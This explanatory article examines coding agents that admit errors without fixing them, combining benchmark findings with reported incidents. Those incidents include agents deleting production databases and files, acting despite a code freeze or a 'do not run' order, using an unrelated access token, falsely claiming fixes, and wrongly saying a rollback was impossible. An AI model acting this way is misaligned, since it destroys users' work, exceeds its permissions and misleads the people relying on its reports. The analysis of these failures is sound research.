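# Coding agents that persist in errors and apologise without correcting them

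## What a coding agent is, and what this failure consists of

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, issuing commands or edits and reading the results. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are well-known examples. A user types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent searches the project, opens files, changes them and runs the tests, often taking dozens of steps before it reports back. Sometimes an agent makes a mistake, receives clear signs of it, and apologises when the user complains, but doesn't correct it.

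### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns it into an agent by running its commands, returning the results and enforcing permissions. As Willison describes in *How coding agents work*, the harness first lists the tools that the model may request, such as tools for reading a file or running a command in the terminal. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, the harness extracts it, executes it and adds the result to the text that the model will read next.

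That text is the context, and it is the only record the model has of the task. The model keeps no memory from one step to the next, so the harness sends the whole conversation again each time, including the model's own earlier words and actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reports that each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A mistaken statement from the third step is therefore still in the context at the thirtieth. When the context nears its maximum size, the harness replaces the history with a summary. This may remove the mistake, but it can also remove a user's early instructions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

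At each step the model either requests a tool, which continues the loop, or writes a message to the user, which ends it. Harnesses also set limits. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes one that also stops the loop after a maximum number of steps. If the model apologises without requesting a tool, its turn ends and the files stay as they were. Because the message and the edit are separate outputs, the model can write "I have fixed it" without changing any code.

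A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, reasoning, actions and results. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents in use at Meta, represents it as a sequence (u₁, a₁, acc₁, o₁, a₂, acc₂, o₂, …), where u is a user message, a is the model's text and reasoning, acc is the action it requests and o is the observation that comes back. The next a and acc depend on the whole sequence so far, plus any new user message. What an agent writes in a trajectory may differ from what it has done. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

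In an invented example, a user asks an agent to raise a web service's timeout from 30 seconds to 60. The project has two settings files, and the values in `settings_local.py` override those in `settings.py`.

1. The model requests a search for the word "timeout". The harness returns two matches, one in each file.
2. The model requests an edit that changes 30 to 60 in `settings.py`. The harness makes the edit and returns a success message.
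3. The model requests a restart of the service and a printout of the timeout now in force. The result is 30.
4. The model writes to the user that the timeout is now 60 seconds. The user answers that it is still 30.
5. The model replies that the user is right, that it is sorry and that it should have checked. It then requests an edit that sets the timeout in `settings.py` to 60, which it already is, and announces that the problem is solved.

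Nothing in the fifth step touches the file that decides the value.

### Four conditions

The failure has occurred when all of the following hold:

1. The agent has taken a wrong action or is acting on a wrong belief.
2. Evidence of the error has entered the context, from the environment or from the user.
3. The agent acknowledges the error in words, with or without an apology.
4. No correction follows.

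"Belief" means only what the agent's actions take for granted, in this example that `settings.py` controls the timeout. A false premise is a mistaken belief that the agent hasn't checked. A correction is a change in the code, the data or the agent's later actions that removes the error or stops it from happening again.

Without the first condition, the definition would include agents that apologise for correct work, which is a different problem with a different remedy.

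The second condition sets the point after which we can fairly expect a correction. Many errors give no signal. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a benchmark of how AI agents recover from their mistakes, gives the example of a phone-support agent that enables roaming on the wrong line and gets a success message back, so at that point it has no evidence of the error. In the invented run, the evidence arrives at step 3, before the user has complained.

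The third condition excludes agents that are merely stuck. Nanda and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over nearly 43,000 sessions at Meta and found that 5.21% of them contained loops, in which an agent repeats itself and makes little or no progress. A user who watches a loop can see that the problem hasn't been solved. But a user who reads an acknowledgement such as "you're right, I edited the wrong file" has reason to expect the next edit to be in a different file, and may well stop checking.

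The fourth separates the failure from ordinary debugging, in which an agent errs, admits the error and corrects it. Researchers already score correction in two ways, which match the two halves of its definition. Dokme and colleagues inspect the state of the data at the end of a run. Nanda and colleagues examine the agent's conduct. They count an agent that kept rereading an unchanged file as recovered if it makes clear progress over the next 15 steps without repeating that request.

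The timing of the check also matters, because repairs do not always last. In one of the *SecondChance* environments, the agent corrected the error at some point in 84 runs with the help of a repair plan, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. It is sensible to judge the agent when it hands the work back or moves on to something else. An agent that admits an error and asks for permission to reverse it has not failed yet.

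### Acknowledgement against correction

Admitting an error and removing it are separate acts, and an agent can do either without the other. Using the timeout example:

| | Corrects the error | Does not correct the error |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges it | Admits and repairs: writes "I edited the wrong file", then changes `settings_local.py`, and the timeout becomes 60. | Admits and does not repair: writes "I edited the wrong file", then edits `settings.py` again. |
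| Does not acknowledge it | Repairs without comment: changes `settings_local.py` and reports only that the timeout is 60. | Does neither: reads the value 30 and starts on the next task. |

The failure belongs in the upper right cell, and *SecondChance*, by Dokme and colleagues, has the most direct evidence that real models fail this way. It restored simulated environments to the moment just after an agent's error and let 12 models continue from there, with varying amounts of help. The tasks are mostly customer service and personal apps, not programming, but the loop is the same. On 18 telecom errors with a known fix, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of its runs and corrected none, although its prompt contained a plan for the repair. Qwen3-4B told the user in 67% and corrected 17%. The samples are small, with one run per error, and the plan told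 the models to explain the error to the user, so some of them did so because they were instructed to. But the plan also described the repair, which these models mostly failed to complete. GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model in the study, completed 13 of the 18 recoveries.

Without a plan, most models fell in the lower right cell. No model except GPT-6.1-sol mentioned the error in more than 6% of its telecom runs, even after being told that an error existed. In ordinary conversation, an apology is also weak evidence that a model has changed its position. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 58.7% of apologetic replies to a user's challenge kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of replies that didn't apologise.

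Whether an agent is at fault for fixing an error without telling the user depends on what it broke. Dokme and colleagues don't call it a "complete recovery" if the agent never tells the user. That seems right when the agent has broken a customer's phone line, but few developers would want to be told about a typo that the agent fixed ten seconds later.

The distinction between the two columns is not always clear. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests, cleared up the ambiguity in a later turn, and had a model look for traces of the abandoned reading in the final output. The score for such traces was 0.256 in coding tasks and 0.125 in writing tasks. They attribute this to early assumptions in code spreading into interfaces and data structures, where a local patch does not reach them. The models are old by now, but the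 same problem could plausibly arise in any codebase. An agent that leaves such traces has corrected part of its error, and whatever still causes wrong behaviour counts as uncorrected.

### What the definition leaves out

An error that nobody has noticed does not meet the second condition. Such errors may well be the larger problem, but they are hard to count from conversation logs. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes of misalignment in 20,574 real coding sessions. They counted only episodes in which the developer objected, so the total leaves out mistakes that the developer fixed without comment or never saw. Automatic tests can miss such errors too. In the personal-app tasks of *SecondChance*, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

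Deliberate deception requires more than the four conditions: the model would also have to represent the repair as not done and write the opposite in order to mislead. The definition covers only the model's words and the state of the files, which an outsider can inspect, and not the model's purpose. The final message of the invented run is false, but the record doesn't show why the model wrote it. A claim of deception would need further evidence, such as reasoning text in which the model notes that the edit changed nothing and then plans to report success anyway.

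Giving way to a user who is wrong is harder to distinguish from this failure, because the agent's words can be identical in both cases. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) separates the two by whether the work met each requirement before and after the feedback. In a false reversal, the work met the requirement until the agent broke it in response to a mistaken complaint. In a missed correction, the user rightly complained that the work did not meet the requirement, and the defect remained. The failure defined here is a missed correction accompanied by an acknowledgement.

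An agent's readiness to act on a complaint is weak evidence of which of these is happening. In interactive coding tests with simulated users, Bui found that standard Gemini agents made unnecessary edits after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Most of those edits did no harm; for the two models with reported figures, false reversals came to 5.0% and 7.9%. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) got much worse results when they accused agents of faults that the agents could not check. The most susceptible of 14 models damaged correct work in 60.06% of its runs. Some agents accepted the blame but left the work intact, which Mao and colleagues call verbal capitulation. The agent's reply looks the same as when it admits a real error without repairing it, so telling the two apart requires knowing whether the work was correct before the complaint.

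Confusing excessive agreement with missed corrections would do practical harm, because a fix for the first can cause more of the second. Bui found that telling a model to stand firm on exam questions reduced false reversals only by making it reject more valid hints.

### Damage that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a database table. It reports the deletion, apologises, explains that it cannot restore the data, and stops. The first three conditions hold, but it would be odd to call this the same failure, since the agent had no better course open to it after the deletion. The second half of the definition of correction still applies, because the agent can change its later actions so that the error does not recur. The only correction available is to stop deleting, and the failure occurs if the agent runs the same command on the next table. The logs of Tang and colleagues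 include a similar case, in which an agent admitted trying a second time to make a change that would have deleted a pool of user accounts.

Cases like this are a normal hazard of the work. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, but Anthropic states that it has no such restore point for actions on databases, remote services or deployments. An error can also become impossible to repair as soon as the agent makes it. Dokme and colleagues went through 30 trajectories state by state and could locate the exact point at which repair became impossible in nine cases. In all nine, the erroneous action itself made repair impossible.

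However, an agent's statement that nothing can be done is not proof, and it excuses the agent only if someone has checked that no fix exists. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues tried to determine whether each of their 129 errors could be fixed. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that none was possible for 15, and could not decide the other 57. No run corrected any of the 15 unfixable errors, but runs corrected four of the undecided ones.

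### A sincere repair aimed at the wrong cause

Suppose the agent in the timeout example admits that the value is still wrong, blames an outdated cache, clears it and reports the problem fixed, but the service still gives up after 30 seconds. Although the agent made a real attempt, this counts as the failure under the definition because the error remains. Misdiagnosis is common enough for this classification to matter. Tang and colleagues found it in 11.56% of their episodes, most often because the agent settled on a plausible reading of the project before it had looked at enough of it.

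The ruling can count an honest attempt as a failure. Excusing agents that seem sincere would mean relying mainly on their own prose, which an unrepaired apology gives us reason to doubt. A wrong guess is not yet the failure while the agent keeps testing and looking, since debugging consists largely of wrong guesses. But each misdirected repair also brings a new belief about the cause, and the next test supplies evidence against it. An agent that reads the value 30 again, concedes that the cache was not the problem and then clears the cache once more has now failed in the same way over its diagnosis.

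The remaining case is an agent that tries several causes, finds none of them right and tells the user so. It stays in the upper right cell because its error is still in place. It is the mildest case there, since the user knows that the timeout is still 30.

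## Documented cases

In nearly all the incidents that reached the news, an agent deleted a database or folder that its user needed and then apologised. Bug trackers and user forums contain less dramatic reports, in which an agent admits a bug, describes the fix, and then reapplies the broken code or runs nothing at all. These reports fit the definition more closely than most of the famous deletions do, but they are much less thoroughly documented.

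### Replit: a rollback that worked after all

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. The project was under a code freeze, a standing order to leave the live system alone. Fortune, drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent nevertheless wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

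When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said that it had run commands without permission, panicked at empty query results and "destroyed months of work in seconds". The panic may or may not explain the deletion, but the reply doesn't otherwise identify the mistaken belief behind it.

The agent's next mistake was much clearer: it told Lemkin that a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier saved state, would not work in this situation. Lemkin recovered the data himself, but he would have given it up if he had believed the agent. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, describes a rollback that reverses database changes as well as code, and the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that users could restore a whole project with one click.

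Masad also publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which serves the live app. Much of the rest of the account depends on Lemkin alone. The Stack points out that he posted neither his exact prompts nor the whole sequence of events, and describes the app as a quickly created pet project. The agent's reference to "months of work" may therefore have been as unreliable as what it said about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that, had he known then what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the database.

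### Gemini CLI: files moved to a folder that did not exist

In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. He had asked it to move the contents of a folder of experiments into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved the files to a destination that did not exist. Windows can treat such a move as a rename, so by his account each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it.

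The agent searched for the files, could not find them, and told Gupta that it had failed him completely, blaming its own incompetence. It had falsely assumed that the new folder existed, an error that is unusually easy to identify because one look at the parent folder would have shown that the new folder was missing. Gupta published the exchange himself. His explanation of how the files disappeared is less certain than the fact that the agent never checked whether the folder existed.

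### PocketOS: nine seconds and a written confession

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Jer Crane, describes an incident at PocketOS, the company he founded. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

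1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to resolve it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
2. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions.
3. It sent a single deletion request, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. The production database disappeared, and so did its backups, because Railway keeps them in the same volume. All this took nine seconds.

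Crane then asked the agent why it had done it. The agent quoted a rule against guessing and conceded that guessing was "exactly what I did". It had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It also listed the principles it had broken: it had not verified its guess, nobody had asked for a deletion, it had not understood the command, and it had not read Railway's documentation. Crane treats this as testimony from the agent "on the record". The agent did identify its false assumption precisely, but only after the deletion, when Crane asked.

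More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the volume. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. When customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, the rental firms had no record of their reservations, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The missing data was recovered only later.

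Crane is an injured party who had already contacted lawyers, and he wrote during the dispute. But he printed the command the agent had sent, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied publicly that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", which suggests Cooper didn't doubt that it happened.

### Clean-up commands that reached the wrong files

In several reports from 2026, the agent did the damage while cleaning up after itself. In August a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to make a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it. The computer ran Windows, but the agent was working in a Unix-style shell, where the folder `C:\Users\` appears as `/c/Users/`. The agent apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for its stray backup.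 It ran `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, on the user's real profile folder, `/c/Users/harih/`, and then wrote "Sorry, typo."

The user said the entire drive was lost, but the command covers only the profile folder. It is unclear whether the files were recovered. The agent deleted them while trying to correct what it believed was a small error of its own, and it did so without first apologising or checking. Replacing empty apologies with prompt action therefore does not help if the agent acts on another false premise.

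A second loss that month happened during a test of a safeguard against accidental deletion. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed that agents left junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, for a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and clear it afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Fable proposed extra logic to avoid deleting files that were still in use, and Guillemot found the resulting code far too complicated. Fable then started a fresh copy of itself to look for flaws in the script. Anthropic's harness classified the work as risky and switched to an older model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 ran the safety test, and 700 GB disappeared, including a week's work. Tom's Hardware attributes the loss to a collision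 between variables, the named values in a script. The report centres on the deletion rather than any apology, so the case is included here for how the error arose.

In September a developer set Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the jobs went well. One was to rebuild a testing environment, and the developer had told the agent to modify only the copy, not the original, according to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026). The copy contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere on the disk. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent did not recognise them as links and followed them into the live project. A clean-up script that the agent had written itself deleted the files, according to Developpez.com's *Un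 agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*.

TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that a script damaged 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The script also damaged the local Git repository, which stores the project's history, and SC Media UK describes that history as unrecoverable. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

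The instruction to touch only the copy did not help, because the agent was wrong about where the copy ended. An agent with that misunderstanding can destroy the original while following the instruction as it understands it. In the Replit case, by contrast, the agent admitted to breaking an explicit instruction.

An agent may cause damage through an action the user did not approve. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes approving a fix the agent had proposed. The agent then deleted about 128 GB, including nearly everything on the desktop. It wrote "I'm sorry — this is on me" and explained that it had meant to remove one leftover build folder, but the path "broke apart" because it had used quotation marks incorrectly in the command. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and the agent said it could not restore the files. The user had backups.

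### William Baude's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes and went to lunch. When he came back, his current syllabus and a year of class notes were gone. Cross dates the deletion to 4 November 2026.

Baude posted a screenshot of Claude's message. The fullest account of it is in Chinese, in Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). Claude had found a wrong page reference but failed to change the notes. Before Baude had noticed anything, it told him that it had accidentally deleted the syllabus and the class notes in the top-level folder, and that it had not yet restored any of them. It asked whether he could recover the files through Dropbox, the file-storage service, or whether it should try. Baude restored everything from Dropbox.

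The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes a different passage, in which Claude tells Baude that he is right to be angry and blames its own "carelessness". This sounds like a reply to a complaint, so Claude probably sent two messages, an unprompted report and a later apology. Someone who read only the headline would think Claude was another agent that just apologised after the damage, but it had also reported the loss and offered to help.

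This account does not identify a mistaken belief behind the error. Cross notes that neither the model nor the interface it used to access Baude's files is public, so the cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in the file tools or overly broad permissions.

### The everyday form

In its everyday form, this failure doesn't destroy anyone's database, and it seldom makes the news. The closest match to the definition is issue 32656 in Claude Code's public bug tracker on GitHub, preserved on a third-party site under its title, *Claude prioritizes apologetic acknowledgment over actually fixing the reported error*. According to the report, when a user points out an error, Claude acknowledges the complaint, then either claims to have fixed the error without running any tool or runs exactly the same broken code or database query again.

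The issue describes this as the sixth phase of a longer chain of failures, set out in issue 32650, and refers to issue 32281 for the variant in which no tool runs. It is therefore a user's generalisation from several incidents, not a record of one. The user suggests that the "fix" comes from the same reasoning that produced the error, which is a reasonable guess. The site that copied the issue gives a different cause, a retry loop with no exit condition, which could explain the agent that keeps running the broken query but not the one that announces a fix and stops.

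In *how claude web is broken*, Bram Cohen reports that Claude's web version sometimes insists that it is making changes when nothing changes, and that once this starts it tends to continue. He attributes the problem to the harness. To edit a file there, Claude must reproduce the passage it is replacing, sometimes dozens of lines, from memory and without a typo. If the passage doesn't match the file, the tool changes nothing but still returns "OK". Claude also had no way to read the file again. Cohen proposes that the tool return an error message instead.

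On this account, Claude has no evidence of its error until a user objects that nothing has changed, and the definition applies from then on. If Claude apologises and sends another edit based on the same faulty memory of the file, it has failed in the sense defined here, even though most of the blame lies with a misleading tool.

Crane cites another variant from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands. A member of the Cursor team publicly attributed this to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. A bug in enforcing that mode would explain why the harness let the commands through, but not why the model requested them right after acknowledging the instruction.

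In August 2025, users shared screenshots in which Gemini, stuck on a coding problem, repeatedly called itself a failure and a disgrace. While it did this, it did no work on the problem. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied publicly that this was an infinite looping bug and that the company was working on a fix. A model that has begun to repeat a phrase can keep repeating it without any distress. The bug explains the repetition, but not why the repeated phrase was one of self-reproach.

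Users who encounter a loop often cannot tell which company's software caused it. In February 2026, a Cursor user running Opus 4.6 reported an *Infinite loop bug with AI being self aware*. Cursor's staff replied that the loop came from Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which runs its own agent and tools inside the editor, and referred the user to Anthropic.

### Late apologies and apologies in place of repair

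The table shows which of the definition's last three conditions each main case meets. All the cases meet the first condition, a wrong action or belief.

| Case | Did evidence of the error reach the agent? | Did it acknowledge the error? | Did it correct the error? | Does the case fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, at the latest when Lemkin asked | Yes, when asked | No; it denied that a working remedy would work | Yes |
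| Gemini CLI | Yes, when it could not find the files | Yes | No; the files had probably been overwritten | Only if a repair was possible |
| PocketOS | Yes, at the latest when Crane asked | Yes, when asked | No; recovery may have been beyond its reach | Doubtful |
| Home directory, August | Yes, by the time it replied | Yes, in two words | None reported | Doubtful |
| 48,000 files, September | Yes | Yes | None reported; the Git history was beyond repair | Doubtful |
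| Baude's notes | Yes | Yes, before he noticed | It offered to try; Baude restored the files | No |
| Claude Code issue 32656 | Yes, from the user | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini's self-reproach | Probably | Yes, repeatedly | None shown | Probably |

In most of the deletions, the harm was complete within seconds or minutes, before the agent had written anything about it, so a better apology would have changed nothing. A check before the command ran would have helped. In the everyday loops, the code is still there and the agent could repair the error on each new turn, but it apologises instead.

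Among the well-known cases, Lemkin's fits this pattern best. Replit's agent apologised for deleting his data, then falsely told him that a rollback was impossible. The deletion was more dramatic, but the false statement could have stopped him from recovering the data, a point that headlines about a "catastrophic failure" mostly missed.

The PocketOS case is harder to classify. Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it gave him a long confession. His account doesn't mention asking it to recover anything, so it would be unfair to say the agent confessed instead of making a repair he had requested. The agent might have offered to look for other copies of the data, but the only usable backup Crane's company had was three months old. Even if the loss was final, the agent could still have failed by repeating the deletion, but none of the accounts of these cases describes an agent doing that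 after admitting the damage.

Claude's early acknowledgement in Baude's case was useful because Claude named the missing files, made clear that they were still missing, and suggested a way to recover them. The September agent may have been similarly forthcoming. Fadilpašić (2026) reports that it apologised, and takes the title *I broke something* from its own words. The agent seems to have volunteered this admission, although it is not certain that it did so before the developer noticed the damage. If it did, it was candid at once, but its apology could not restore lost data as a backup could.

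Early reporting matters because some damage gets worse by the minute. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, reports that a Claude Code agent ran a deletion script in the background, noticed that files were vanishing and tried to kill the process. The deletion lasted four minutes. During that time the computer sent its solid-state drive a list of the freed blocks, and the drive erased them, so recovery software later found the file names but only zeros in place of the contents. If the account is right, the agent recognised its error and tried to stop the damage rather than merely apologising, but it acted too late to save the files.

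### How far the accounts can be trusted

Nearly all of these stories began with a post by the person who suffered the loss. Executives at Replit and Railway responded publicly to the two database deletions, so those cases are better supported than the rest. The September case rests on a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, and Cross states that nobody has independently verified it. The number of articles about a case adds little evidence. For example, SC Media UK summarised TechRadar's coverage, which relied on the same Reddit post. Baude's case is better supported than most because a named professor published the agent's message, but the screenshot doesn't show the commands that preceded the message.

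Users can also blame the wrong program. In late March 2026, a Claude Code user filed issue 40710, reporting that the agent was resetting the project's files every ten minutes and destroying all unsaved changes to the code. The next day, Bob (2026) repeated this as fact in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* and explained how readers could protect themselves. The user later found that the cause was a tool they had written and left running for testing, which reset the folder every time it checked for updates. The detailed evidence in the original report had all been consistent with Claude Code being the cause.

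In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one contributor describes how everything in a friend's Documents folder on a Mac vanished on 22 September 2026, the day the friend first used the Codex app. The agent's task was to fill in a spreadsheet, and it had permission to access only a subfolder. Its log contained no command to delete or move anything in the Documents folder, and the computer's Trash had changed five seconds before the first session began. The contributor concluded that the fault might lie in the app's first launch rather than in anything the agent did.

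Faults in the product can also make an agent seem more likely to persist in errors than its underlying model is. Anthropic found that a bug introduced in Claude Code on 26 March 2026 made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, but the bug made it do so on every turn that followed. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Claude Code also used a lower default level of reasoning effort from 4 March to 7 April. Complaints about repetition from those weeks may be partly due to the bug and the lower effort setting.

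The bug probably doesn't explain issue 32656. GitHub numbers entries in the order users file them, and this one came about 8,000 places before issue 40710, which dates from the end of March. It could still fall within the weeks of reduced effort.

These cases don't show how often such failures happen. Nobody knows how many clean-up commands ran safely for each one that emptied a home directory, because users have little reason to report a command that worked. Reporting is also uneven between the two forms. A lost database attracts news coverage, but someone who spends twenty minutes with an agent that keeps saying "you're right" and changes nothing will usually just fix the line by hand. News coverage therefore makes deletions look like the typical case, while the apology loop, which may well be far more common, is recorded mostly in bug reports and session logs.

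## Wrong premises: how an agent goes astray without noticing

Benchmark runs are better evidence of how a mistaken belief arises than news reports of lost databases. The harness records every command and result, while news reports usually preserve the agent's last messages but few of the steps that led to the damage. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) read such records step by step to find where failed runs went wrong. The most common cause was a false premise, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came about ten steps after the error.

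### The runs

The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 command-line exercises, each with written instructions and tests. A run passes only if the final state of the environment satisfies the tests. Zhao and colleagues, most of them at University College London, combined seven models with three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) and kept the 89 tasks on which they could compare all 21 combinations. That left 1,794 usable runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and 1,184 of those runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the whole run and decided the final labels.

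The models date from 2025. Three are closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four have open weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Their pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%, depending on the harness. By October 2026 the best systems had reached 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a later version with a different set of tasks, according to *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026). So current agents fail much less often on this kind of work, and their remaining failures may have a different mix of causes.

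### Decisive error, lock-in and first visible sign

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run:

- The decisive error, *t*_err, is the mistaken step that, seen in hindsight, determined that the run would fail. It need not be the first mistake.
- Lock-in, *t*_lock, is the point after which they observed no successful recovery.
- The first visible sign, *t*_obs, is the first result that shows something has gone wrong. Some runs never produce one.

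The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came in the first third of the run.

These marks define two intervals. The fix window, *t*_lock − *t*_err, is how long the agent could still recover, and the observability lag, *t*_obs − *t*_lock, is how long a locked-in error stays hidden. Subtracting the medians suggests a fix window of about five steps, but the median window within a run was only one step. The two figures differ because the windows vary a great deal. In 39.1% of failed runs the error locked in at once, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

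The lag can also be negative, because a warning sometimes appears while recovery is still possible. But the medians suggest that many agents first see clear evidence of the error only after the run has locked in. Until they see that evidence, agents with a false premise don't meet the second condition of the failure defined earlier, because nothing in their context contradicts the premise.

### A `cd` command that went nowhere

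In one run, GPT-5 in the Terminus2 harness had to build a website inside a Git repository.

1. At step 2 the agent sent a command to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes the current folder. The terminal printed nothing.
2. The agent took this to mean that the move had worked, but it was still in the folder `/app`, where it had started. This was the decisive error.
3. At step 6 it sent two Git commands to set up a branch, a separate line of work in the repository. Again it saw no output, and it went on to build the site in `/app`. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in here.
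4. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote every page of the site without a single error message.
5. At step 23 it tried to add the pages to the repository, and Git replied that `/app` was not a repository. This was the first visible sign, 17 steps after lock-in.

A successful `cd` prints nothing either, so the lack of output was consistent with success. The search for the repository may have found nothing. In that case the command, as the agent wrote it, stays in the current folder without an error. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the mistake. Gemini CLI made the same kind of error when it moved Anuraag Gupta's files into a folder it had failed to create.

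Git normally prints an error when someone runs the commands from step 6 outside a repository, but the published excerpt doesn't show one. The harness may have failed to capture the error, or the excerpt may leave it out. If the agent did receive it, the agent had more warning than the excerpt shows.

### "sudo: not found"

In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the MiniSWE harness, had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` with particular access rules. It began its first command with `sudo`, a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and the terminal returned `sudo: not found`. This error means only that the program isn't installed, but the agent wrote that it didn't seem to have the privileges to use `sudo`.

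The agent's second command created the folder without `sudo` and then used `sudo` to add a group of users. The agent joined the two parts with `&&`, which runs the second part only if the first succeeds. The terminal again printed `sudo: not found`. That message came from the second part, so the first must have already created `/srv/shared`. But the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder, and switched to one under `/tmp`. When the same message appeared, it decided that it couldn't create folders there either.

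The agent tried once more, got the same message a fourth time, and finally built everything in its home folder, `/root`. That is the administrator's home folder, so the agent probably had full rights from the start and never needed `sudo`. Its last check confirmed that the access rules were in place, but it ran this check on the wrong folder. A check that relies on a false premise can pass without revealing that the premise is false.

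### What causes decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error to one of nine causes in three groups. In the largest group, which they call epistemic, the agent had the information it needed, or could have obtained it, but ignored, forgot or misread it.

| Group | Cause | What happens | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | The agent acts on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
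| | Specification neglect | It ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | It misinterprets a result or error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | It continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | It acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | It lacks knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | It chooses a reasonable plan but can't carry it out | 8.8% |
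| Environment (9.4%) | External blocker | Something outside the agent prevents success | 8.8% |
| | Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

The epistemic group was the largest in all 21 combinations of model and harness, although its share ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. The figure for false premises alone is less certain. Zhao and colleagues count the `sudo` run as a false premise, but "output misreading" would fit just as well, and the agent arguably had a knowledge gap about what the message means. Different classification rules could therefore move many runs between rows, but they would change the epistemic total only if they moved runs to another group.

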